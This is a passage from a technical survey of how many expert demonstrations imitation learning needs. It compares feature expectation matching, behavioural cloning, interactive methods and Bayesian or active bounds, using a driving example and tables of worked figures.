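| Moulin and co-authors, as Li and colleagues report | Learner sees only the states | Discounted, transitions linear in d features | Scale factor W, here 1 | W²/((1 − γ)²ε²) (100) |

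The first two rows differ by a factor of H because the driver has H chances to meet an unfamiliar state in the first construction and only one in the second. In the first, a driver who copies the expert moves to a new random state at each step, and any other action leads to a state without reward for the rest of the episode. At each step, the chance of meeting a state that the demonstrations missed is about S/m, and each mistake can lose up to H in reward. In the second, the driver stays in the starting state, so only that state can be unfamiliar.

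Both bounds grow with the number of states because, unlike the largest-gap formula, they allow any reward between 0 and 1 in every state.

For the setting in the last row, Li and colleagues also report a lower bound of d/((1 − γ)²ε²) on interaction with the environment. With d = 15 this is 1,500, while the best upper bound they list is about 107 million, so the amount of interaction such a learner needs is still very uncertain. They also prove their own interaction bound for episodes with a total reward of at most 1, but it contains the factor exp(−m) and quickly becomes negligible as the number of demonstrations m grows.

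### Faster rates with entropy regularisation

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that one form of feature matching has an error of order 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The learner maximises its reward plus β times the entropy of its actions, a measure of how random they are. For any β above zero, each reward has a single best policy, which gives every action some probability and better actions more.

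The learner chooses the weights θ that minimise

J*(θ) − θ · μ̂_E,

where J*(θ) is the highest value, including the entropy bonus, that any policy can achieve under θ. The slope of this function is the difference between the learner's feature totals and the demonstrated average. At a minimum inside the allowed set of weights, the two are therefore equal.

The 1/n result requires the following:

- The episodes have a fixed length, the demonstrations are independent, and the learner can solve the planning problem.
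- The reward is linear in d features, with bounds on the weights and on the feature totals.
- β is fixed and positive.
- Every change in the weights changes the learner's behaviour.
- The number of demonstrations exceeds a threshold, which rises as β falls or as the behaviour becomes less sensitive to the weights.

The driving features fail the fourth condition, because adding the same amount to all five position weights doesn't change the learner's behaviour. The designer can drop one of the five features, or treat weight vectors that produce the same behaviour as equivalent, which the paper also allows.

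Under these conditions, the squared error of the weights is, with high probability, at most of order d*/n plus a term that shrinks as 1/n². The paper measures this error so that a change in the weights counts more if it affects behaviour more. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectories, which is the average log ratio of a trajectory's probability under the expert to its probability under the learner, falls at the same rate. If no reward in the class reproduces the expert, the divergence falls towards a fixed multiple of the smallest divergence that any reward in the class achieves.

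The effective dimension d* equals βd when the environment is deterministic and the expert is optimal for some reward in the class, with entropy included in the objective. In a random environment, d* has an additional term for the copied noise, which is the variation in feature totals that the environment causes. Fitting the same family of policies to the recorded actions avoids this term but makes the optimisation non-convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any practical algorithm is statistically optimal in random environments.

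They also prove that, for large enough n, every method has a squared weight error of at least cβd/n with probability at least 1/2 for some expert, even if the method knows the expert's weights approximately in advance. This lower bound matches the upper bound in deterministic environments, up to logarithmic factors.

These results don't show that 1/ε demonstrations are enough to limit the lost reward, because both 1/n quantities behave like squared errors, while the reward depends on the error itself. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* bounds the main part of the loss by √(6σ²D), where D is the divergence. With σ = 10, this bound allows a loss of 2.4 when D = 0.01, and still allows 0.24 when D = 0.0001.

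If the true reward belongs to the class, the paper bounds the loss directly. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

βΔ_H + 2B_θ ( √(2 tr(Σ) ln(2/δ)/n) + 4B_φ ln(2/δ)/n ),

where Δ_H is the largest possible difference in entropy between policies, B_θ and B_φ limit the lengths of the weights and of the feature totals, and tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the feature totals. The first term is the price of making the learner act more randomly than the reward requires. Letting β shrink as 1/√n preserves the usual 1/√n rate, and setting β = 0 removes the term. For the driving features, with weights of length at most 1 and β = 0, the bound gives about 5,820 demonstrations, close to the 5,630 found earlier for Euclidean matching.

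### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning on the demonstrations to fit a policy that predicts the expert's action in each state. It needs a record of the expert's actions and a class of policies that contains the expert's policy or a close approximation to it. Feature expectation matching instead needs a model of the environment and a list of reward features.

The traditional objection to behavioural cloning is that its errors compound. If a learner makes a mistake with probability e at each step and never recovers from the first one, it loses about eH²/2 over an episode of H steps. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* shows that this analysis is too pessimistic for a learner that minimises the logarithmic loss, the sum of −ln p over the recorded actions, where p is the probability the learner gave to each action.

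The proof considers whole trajectories instead of single steps. A deterministic expert and the learner behave identically until their first disagreement, so the probability of any disagreement during an episode is the same whichever of them is in control. The loss is at most this probability times R, the largest possible total reward. For a finite class Π of candidate policies that contains the expert, minimising the logarithmic loss makes the probability small enough that

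m ≥ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/ε

demonstrations are sufficient. The length of the episode matters only through R and the size of the policy class. The table compares this formula with the largest-gap formula for a deterministic expert, with δ = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step.

| Method | 10 steps, ε = 1 | 10 steps, ε = 0.1 | 100 steps, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with 15 features | 1,280 | 127,939 | 127,939 |
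| Cloning, one million candidate policies | 1,401 | 14,004 | 14,004 |
| Cloning, any fixed rule for 100 states and 5 actions | 13,171 | 131,707 | 131,707 |
| Cloning, a separate rule for each step | 129,051 | 1.29 million | 12.9 million |

Feature expectation matching needs fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning when the tolerance ε is loose and the class of possible expert policies is large. Cloning compares better as ε shrinks or the episode length H grows, because the number of demonstrations it needs grows linearly in 1/ε and H, while the number for matching grows quadratically in both. Cloning loses its advantage on long episodes if it has to learn a separate rule for each step, because the policy class then also grows with H.

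Cloning also loses its advantage when the expert is stochastic. It then needs of order σ² ln|Π|/ε² demonstrations, which can be as large as H² ln|Π|/ε², compared with H² ln(2k/δ)/ε² for matching. For 100 states and 5 actions, ln|Π| is 161, while ln(2k/δ) is 6.4 in the running example.

Experiments in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* agree with the analysis for deterministic experts. The authors trained an expert network for each task and then trained a new network of the same design on its demonstrations, so the policy class was certain to contain the expert. They scaled the rewards so that longer episodes did not have larger totals. In a simulated walking task, the loss did not depend on episode length, and in the Atari game BeamRider it fell slightly as episodes got longer. In a task that required closing sequences of brackets in the right order, the loss increased with length, which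 the authors attribute to the expert having to be more complex to handle longer sequences.

With a human expert, the policy class may not be able to represent the expert's behaviour. If the best available policy disagrees with a deterministic expert in 1 per cent of steps, the standard bound on the loss from cloning increases by RH × 0.01. With R = H = 10, this increase is 1, which is the whole tolerance in the running example. The bound for matching has no such term if the learner's states include everything the expert reacts to, but matching has a similar problem when the features don't represent the reward.

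Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour similarly recommend inferring a reward when a simple reward explains a policy that is hard to describe, and cloning when the policy itself is simple but no reward in the class produces it. They also cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz and co-authors showing that, in the worst case, methods that learn smooth policies from demonstrations alone, without using the dynamics, make errors that grow exponentially with episode length. A learner that knows the dynamics and the reward class avoids this growth, provided it can estimate the expert's totals.

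### Imitation through value functions, and when interaction helps

*Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) describes a method, SPOIL, that assumes neither a known environment nor a simple expert. It relies on an identity for the loss of any policy π:

V(π_E) − V(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × average of [ Q(s, a) − Q(s, π) ].

The average runs over the expert's states and actions, weighted by occupancy. Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, and Q(s, π) is its average over the actions that π would take. If Q is known, the recorded pairs are enough to estimate the average over the expert's states and actions. SPOIL doesn't know Q, so in each round it picks the function from a given class that makes the current policy look worst against the recordings. It then raises the probability of actions to which this function gives high values. At the end it returns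 the policy from a randomly chosen round.

If the action values of every policy are linear in d known features, SPOIL needs on the order of d/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) demonstrations. With d = 15, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this expression equals 150,000, compared with 1,500 for the corresponding expression for Abbeel and Ng's projection method, which assumes a known environment. For more general value functions, the dependence worsens to 1/((1 − γ)⁸ε⁴). The linearity assumption is strong, and the 15 driving features almost certainly don't satisfy it, for the same reason that they can't be used to predict the transitions.

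A learner that can interact with the environment can avoid guessing value functions. A reward and a model of the transitions together determine the optimal policy, so Li and colleagues use the demonstrations only to identify the reward, and the learner learns the transitions through interaction. Suppose there are a million candidate rewards and 10⁵⁰ candidate transition models, and each pair has a different optimal policy. Behavioural cloning then has to choose among 10⁵⁶ policies, so the logarithm in its bound is about nine times (56/6) as large as the logarithm for the rewards alone.

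Interaction therefore helps most when the environment is complicated and the reward is simple, but it does not remove the 1/ε² requirement for a random expert. Li and colleagues' upper bound also depends on the variance of the expert's total reward, which includes randomness from the traffic, so the bound still grows as 1/ε² even for a deterministic expert if the environment is random.

In DAgger, a well-known interactive method, the learner acts and the expert says what they would have done in each state. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* proves that this interaction can't improve on behavioural cloning in the worst case when the same policy is used at every step. If each step has its own policy, DAgger's bound replaces the largest total reward R with the most reward that a single wrong action can lose. If a wrong lane change loses at most 1 in a task with a largest total reward of 10,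 the number of demonstrations falls by a factor of about ten, apart from a logarithmic term.

The same paper constructs tasks in which asking the expert questions helps far more. In one, the expert's first action is random and very hard to predict, but a simple second action can correct any first choice. A learner that only has recordings must reproduce the complicated first step, while one that can ask questions ignores it and learns the correction, which takes a handful of episodes however complicated the first step is.

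In another task, the expert tells the learner how much reward each available action would bring. This information is very useful in states that the learner itself has reached, but adding it to recorded demonstrations does not reduce the number of demonstrations needed. In a third task, one state reveals which of two policies the expert follows. The expert never visits that state, so neither recorded demonstrations nor DAgger can make use of it, but a learner that explores deliberately identifies the expert's policy almost at once.

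## Checking a learned policy against its guarantee

The formulas for the number of demonstrations apply before anyone has recorded any, so they must cover the worst possible expert and reward. Once a policy exists, a designer can measure how closely it matches the expert and calculate a bound for that policy alone. In published experiments, learners usually did much better than the theorems guarantee, although some of those experiments had no true reward to measure a loss against.

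### What the founding experiments measured

The expert in Abbeel and Ng's gridworld followed the best policy for a true reward that the learner never saw. In each of 20 random instances, the 64 blocks had non-negative reward weights that added up to 1, and typically about six were above zero. Abbeel and Ng varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 100,000 and plotted the value of the best policy on the learner's list as a fraction of the expert's value.

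At first, the two methods that learn one rule per block did better than the method that repeats the expert's recorded action in each square, because they have fewer rules to learn. Feature expectation matching came close to the expert after a few demonstrations, and needed even fewer when its only features were the rewarded blocks.

The largest-gap formula requires many more demonstrations. The best block typically has a weight of about 0.3, so earning 90 per cent of the expert's reward takes a normalised accuracy of about 0.03. For that accuracy, the formula gives 17,440 demonstrations with 64 features and 12,180 with six.

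The driving test had no true reward. The nice and nasty drivers' results appeared earlier, and the table gives the other three styles as shares of time. The "right-lane nice" driver leaves the road to avoid cars, the "right-lane nasty" driver drives beside the road and returns to hit cars, and the "middle-lane" driver ignores them. Neither the drivers nor the learners spent any time in the left lane or off the road on the left.

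| Driver | Collision | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-lane nice, demonstrated | 0.0000 | 0.0033 | 0.7058 | 0.2908 |
| Right-lane nice, learned | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.7447 | 0.2554 |
| Right-lane nasty, demonstrated | 0.0600 | 0.0033 | 0.2908 | 0.7058 |
| Right-lane nasty, learned | 0.0569 | 0.0000 | 0.2666 | 0.7334 |
| Middle-lane, demonstrated | 0.0600 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
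| Middle-lane, learned | 0.0542 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

With an effective horizon of 10, the largest gaps in these three styles are 0.39, 0.28 and 0.06. The nice driver's largest gap is 0.42 and the nasty driver's is 1.47, so only the nasty driver's exceeds the tolerance of 1. The two right-lane drivers have the same demonstrated shares, except that the values for the right lane and the roadside are swapped. Two separate drives are unlikely to agree to four decimal places, so one of the rows may be a copying error.

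The test shows that the learner can match a recording, but not that its loss is small. The published table omits nine of the ten distance features, so the learner and the driver could still score differently under a reward for keeping a certain distance. The two-minute recording may also not reflect how the driver usually drives.

Abbeel and Ng also reported the weights that produced each selected policy and found that they generally made intuitive sense, although the theory guarantees nothing about them. For the nice driver, the largest penalty is on collisions and the largest bonus is on the right lane. But the left and middle lanes have almost the same weight, 0.0077 and 0.0078, even though this driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left.

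Syed and Schapire's driving game allows a stronger conclusion because it has only three features, and the sign of each one's reward weight is known. Their "fast" demonstrator always drove at top speed, never left the road and had 1.1 collisions per second. The projection method reproduced all three figures. Their own algorithm also drove at top speed and stayed on the road, but had only 0.5 collisions per second. If the reward depends only on these features and the signs are right, its policy does at least as well as the demonstrator under any weights with those signs.

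Their theorem did not guarantee this improvement. The demonstrator already had the highest possible totals for speed and for staying on the road, so no policy could do better on all three features, and the game value v* was zero. The learner could still improve on collisions because it could avoid some of them without losing speed or time on the road.

Without any demonstrations, the same algorithm drove at medium speed and had no collisions. The fast demonstrations therefore made it faster but less safe, since a slower car would have fallen behind the demonstrator on speed. Demonstrations from the slow driver, who hit cars and left the road, made no visible difference.

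### Why so few demonstrations are enough

A simple case shows where the theorems' bounds become so loose. Suppose the true reward in the driving task is a single feature with weight 1, and the learner matches the demonstrated average exactly. The learner's loss is then the error in that average. Each row of the table keeps the changes above it and drops one more worst-case assumption.

| Change to the calculation | Demonstrations |
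|---|---|
| None: the largest-gap formula | 1,280 |
| Sampling error may use the whole tolerance, because the match is exact | 320 |
| Only one reward matters, and only a shortfall counts as failure | 150 |
| A normal distribution replaces Hoeffding's inequality | 68 |
| The feature's share of time has a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.25 | 3 |

The last figure is rough, because a normal distribution may poorly describe an average of three drives. To plan with it, a designer would also need to know the reward and the variance in advance. But it shows how an experiment can succeed with a handful of demonstrations when the formula requires over a thousand.

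Part of the difference arises because the guarantee covers the worst-case reward weights, while nobody chooses a real reward to magnify the errors in a particular sample. If the reward spreads its weight equally over ten features with independent errors of similar size, the errors partly cancel and the typical loss is about a third as large.

Another advantage of the gridworld was that its expert was optimal. The learner's list consists of policies that are optimal for guessed rewards, so a guess that is only roughly right can produce a policy as good as the expert's.

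### A check with held-out demonstrations

A designer can get a guarantee for a finished policy from data, without assuming anything about how the expert chooses actions:

1. Fix the features, the limits on their weights and the tolerated loss. Record some extra demonstrations and keep them out of the learning.
2. Compute the learner's feature totals. If the model of the environment is in doubt, run the policy for real and allow for sampling error in its averages too.
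3. Average each feature over the held-out demonstrations and calculate an interval for the expert's true total, dividing the failure probability among the features.
4. Find the largest loss that any allowed weights and any expert totals within the intervals could produce.
5. Look for behaviour that differs between learner and expert even though the listed features match.

The training demonstrations are sufficient for step 3 if nobody has used them to choose or rescale the features. The intervals describe the expert and cover all the features at once, so they remain valid whichever policy the learner produces. Held-out demonstrations matter most in step 5, where the designer can search the training data for suspicious differences and then measure them on the held-out data.

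The following example uses invented figures, with three features, 400 held-out drives, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. The intervals come from the empirical Bernstein inequality, with a separate variance for each feature. All totals are out of 10, and the learner's totals are exact.

| Feature | Held-out average | Standard deviation between drives | Interval for the expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
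| Right lane | 6.00 | 1.0 | 5.51 to 6.49 | 5.70 |
| Collision | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Following closely | 1.20 | 0.5 | 0.80 to 1.60 | 1.50 |

If a feature has a positive weight, the learner loses most when the expert's total is at the top of its interval. If the weight is negative, the bottom of the interval is the worst case. This gives the largest loss per unit of weight:

| Feature | Positive weight | Negative weight |
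|---|---|---|
| Right lane | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Collision | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Following closely | 0.10 | 0.70 |

If the absolute values of the reward weights add up to at most 1, the loss is at most 0.79, and the worst case is when all the weight is on the right-lane feature. This is below the tolerance of 1, so the policy passes.

Suppose a collision could matter five times as much, so that its weight could reach 5 if all other weights were zero. As with the separate tolerances earlier, the weights share one allowance, so the worst reward still puts everything on a single feature. That feature is now collisions, with a possible loss of 5 × 0.30 = 1.5, so the policy fails. But this loss occurs only if collisions are rewarded. If the designer is sure that collisions are bad, the loss from them is at most 5 × 0.10 = 0.5. The largest possible loss is then 0.79 again, from the right lane, and the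 policy passes without more data.

Step 5 is necessary because the intervals cover only the listed features. A designer who suspects that another feature matters can use a linear program to find its highest and lowest possible totals among all policies that match the learner's totals on the listed features. Abbeel and Ng mention such a program, whose variables are the rates at which a policy takes each action in each state, but they consider exact solutions feasible only for small tasks. If the two totals are close, matching the listed features also controls the new one; otherwise, the designer has to measure the new feature directly.

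In the invented example, suppose the designer suspects that following closely matters more outside the right lane. The learner's totals are 4.3 out of 10 for being outside that lane and 1.5 for following closely. From these alone, its total for doing both at once could be anything from 0 to 1.5. The actual total is 1.2. The expert's held-out average for doing both is 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, which puts the expert's true total between 0 and 0.47.

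If the true reward is −1 for each second of this behaviour, the learner loses at least 0.73 and possibly 1.2. The policy therefore no longer passes, although its original three totals have not changed. The designer should add the combination as a feature and train again.

### Bayesian bounds from a few demonstrations

Feature totals leave out information that the expert's actions give about the reward. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the actions to focus on plausible rewards. They bound a policy's loss relative to the best possible policy for the true reward, rather than the expert.

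Their method needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over reward weights before any data arrive. They use a uniform distribution over all weight vectors whose absolute values add up to 1. It also needs a model of the expert. They assume that the expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(c × Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the highest total reward achievable after that action. A large c describes a nearly optimal expert, and c = 0 describes one who acts at random. The bound then takes four steps:

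1. Combine the prior with the probability of the recorded actions under each reward. The result is the posterior, the distribution over rewards given the data.
2. Draw many rewards from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits rewards in proportion to their probability.
3. For each sampled reward, compute the best achievable value minus the value of the policy under test.
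4. Sort these losses and read off a high percentile, such as the 95th.

In finance, this percentile is called the value at risk. To allow for the limited number of samples, Brown and Niekum use a loss slightly further up the sorted list. In their gridworlds, they ran the walk for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every twentieth of the rest, which left 495 samples. The 95th percentile is at about the 470th sample, and their formula gives the 478th.

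The bound was tested on 200 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features and γ = 0.9, using policies learned by the projection method. It was compared with the loss guaranteed for a given number of demonstrations, obtained by solving Syed and Schapire's formula for that loss.

| Bound on the loss | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Share of trials in which it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
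| 99th percentile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Bound from feature totals | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

They calculate that the formula needs 23,146 demonstrations to reach the 0.94 that their method gives after one demonstration. The feature-total bounds in the table are useless in practice because each square has exactly one active feature, so the total rewards of any two policies differ by at most 10.

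The comparison also makes feature matching look worse than necessary. The formula in the paper's appendix gives about 102 for one demonstration, not 142.59. The largest-gap formula for an exact solver reaches 0.94 with 1,314 demonstrations, which is still far more than one. Most of the remaining difference comes from the prior and the model of the expert.

The experiment favoured both assumptions, because Brown and Niekum drew the true weights at random from those whose absolute values add up to 1, as the prior assumes, and used an optimal expert. When the expert instead acted at random 20 per cent of the time, the bound with c = 50 often fell below the true loss, but values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds. Brown and Niekum leave the choice of c for a particular demonstrator to future work.

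A uniform prior can also favour rewards that spread weight over many features. With 15 features, it gives a combined probability of less than 0.1 per cent to the rewards in which one feature has more than half of the total weight. It therefore almost rules out a driver who cares mostly about avoiding collisions, and a few demonstrations without much traffic would not correct that. The 95 per cent confidence that Brown and Niekum attach to the bound covers only the error from sampling a limited number of rewards, not the effects of a wrong prior.

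The Bayesian bound does have a clear advantage in their driving test. They recorded one drive of 100 steps by a driver who changed lanes at random but avoided collisions, and used it to rank three policies:

| Policy | Collisions | Largest feature gap | 95th percentile of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
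| Stays on the road, hits cars on purpose | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The safe policy ranks last by largest feature gap because it stays in the right lane, while the demonstrator used all three lanes. A reward for using the lanes in the same proportions as the demonstrator would justify that ranking. But the demonstrator's recorded actions show repeated steering away from other cars, which makes such a reward unlikely, and the safe policy ranks first under the Bayesian bound.

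### Deciding when to stop recording

In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) turn this bound into a stopping rule. They normalise the learned policy's loss relative to the best policy by dividing it by the gap between the best policy and a random one. The learner requests demonstrations until the 95th percentile of this normalised loss falls below a chosen threshold. If the prior and the model of the expert are right, the learner can recompute the posterior after every demonstration without correcting for repeated checks, as it would have to with confidence intervals.

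The main comparison was between the Bayesian stopping rule and a rule that holds out some demonstrations and stops collecting more when the learned policy chooses the expert's action in all the held-out ones. In a gridworld and a driving task, the Bayesian rule needed at least 25 per cent fewer demonstrations and was about as accurate. The other rule sets aside data that could have improved the policy, and it counts a different action as an error even when that action is just as good.

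Trinh and colleagues also tested both rules with 11 people and a threshold of 0.3. The Bayesian rule stopped after demonstrations in 22 per cent of the gridworld's states and 25 per cent of the driving states, compared with 64 and 60 per cent for the held-out rule. Participants rated the Bayesian rule's policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. On average, 14 per cent of the participants' gridworld demonstrations and 8 per cent of their driving demonstrations were suboptimal.

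The paper contrasts these results with the classical theorems. For a normalised loss of 0.1, it reports that Abbeel and Ng's theorem requires 1,624,056 demonstrations and Syed and Schapire's requires 3,654,126. Both numbers follow exactly from the formulas with four features, δ = 0.05 and ε(1 − γ) = 0.005, which comes from entering the threshold of 0.1 as ε at γ = 0.95.

But ε is a loss in units of reward, not a fraction of the advantage over a random policy. If the best policy earns 5 more units of reward than a random one, a normalised loss of 0.1 corresponds to ε = 0.5, and the two counts fall to about 65,000 and 146,000. The theorems still require far more demonstrations than the stopping rule, but the published comparison may exaggerate the difference by a lot.

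### Choosing which demonstrations to request

A learner can save more of the expert's time by choosing where each demonstration starts. Trinh and colleagues let the learner request an action in the state with the highest 95th-percentile loss, which reduced the number of demonstrated states by about 13 per cent. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the loss from a given starting state may come from a decision much later in the drive, in which case asking about that later state would be more informative.

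The process continues until the learner's policy is "probably approximately correct", meaning that its loss relative to the best policy is at most ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. The demonstrations are taken as given, so δ bounds the posterior probability of rewards under which the policy loses more than ε. In the guarantee for feature expectation matching, δ is instead the chance of drawing misleading demonstrations, and the reward can be any in the class.

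Their method uses the loss, in each state, from taking the learner's action once and acting optimally afterwards. If this loss is at most ε(1 − γ) in every state, the total loss is at most ε. The method compares the learner's action with each alternative and classes it as correct, approximately correct or wrong. It then selects the demonstration expected to most reduce uncertainty about these classes. A second version gives more weight to states that the learner visits often.

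Bajgar and colleagues prove that this process ends. As long as no policy meets the criterion, there is some state in which the learner's action is wrong with posterior probability at least δ/|S|. Observing the expert there yields at least a fixed minimum of information on average. The initial uncertainty h is finite, so dividing it by that minimum limits the expected number of queries to

4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / ( δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² ), where h ≤ ln 3 × |S||A|(|A| − 1).

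Here β plays the same role as c above. With 100 states, 5 actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 260 billion queries.

The experiments needed far fewer queries. On 10-by-10 grids with two possible starting states, the version weighted by visits met the criterion with ε = δ = 0.1 by the 50th query, and the policies had no true loss. Querying the riskiest state did worse on these grids. The two approaches performed about equally well on 8-by-8 grids where every state could be a starting state, so the advantage of weighting by visits seems to depend on many states being irrelevant.

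An older method requests demonstrations from states where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. In another test, the grid contained a cell that the agent could never leave. All actions there were equally good, so the expert chose among them at random, and the older method kept requesting demonstrations from that cell forever. Bajgar and colleagues' method learned an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials. Their method assumes a finite set of states and a known β, and the true rewards in the random grids came from its prior.

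All these checks apply to one environment. If the traffic changes, the feature totals of both expert and learner change too, and the designer has to test the policy again. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) address this in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by letting the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. They assume a reward that is linear in known features and an expert who maximises that reward plus an entropy bonus. After a warm-up that cycles through all the environments, the learner picks the one that gives the most information about the reward weights that are still uncertain.

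In a test with 100 mazes of 49 squares each, a version without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that cycling through the mazes reached with 100 demonstrations. It often chose mazes whose goals were blocked. In those mazes the expert wandered at random, which revealed that all the reachable squares had the same reward.

For the version with the warm-up, Villin and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the total number of demonstrations. This is faster than the usual 1/√n because the expert exactly maximizes the reward plus the entropy bonus, and the loss is measured on the same objective, so a small error in the weights causes a loss proportional to the square of that error. In other environments, the reward may depend on weights that cannot be learned from the available environments,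 and more demonstrations do not reduce the resulting loss.
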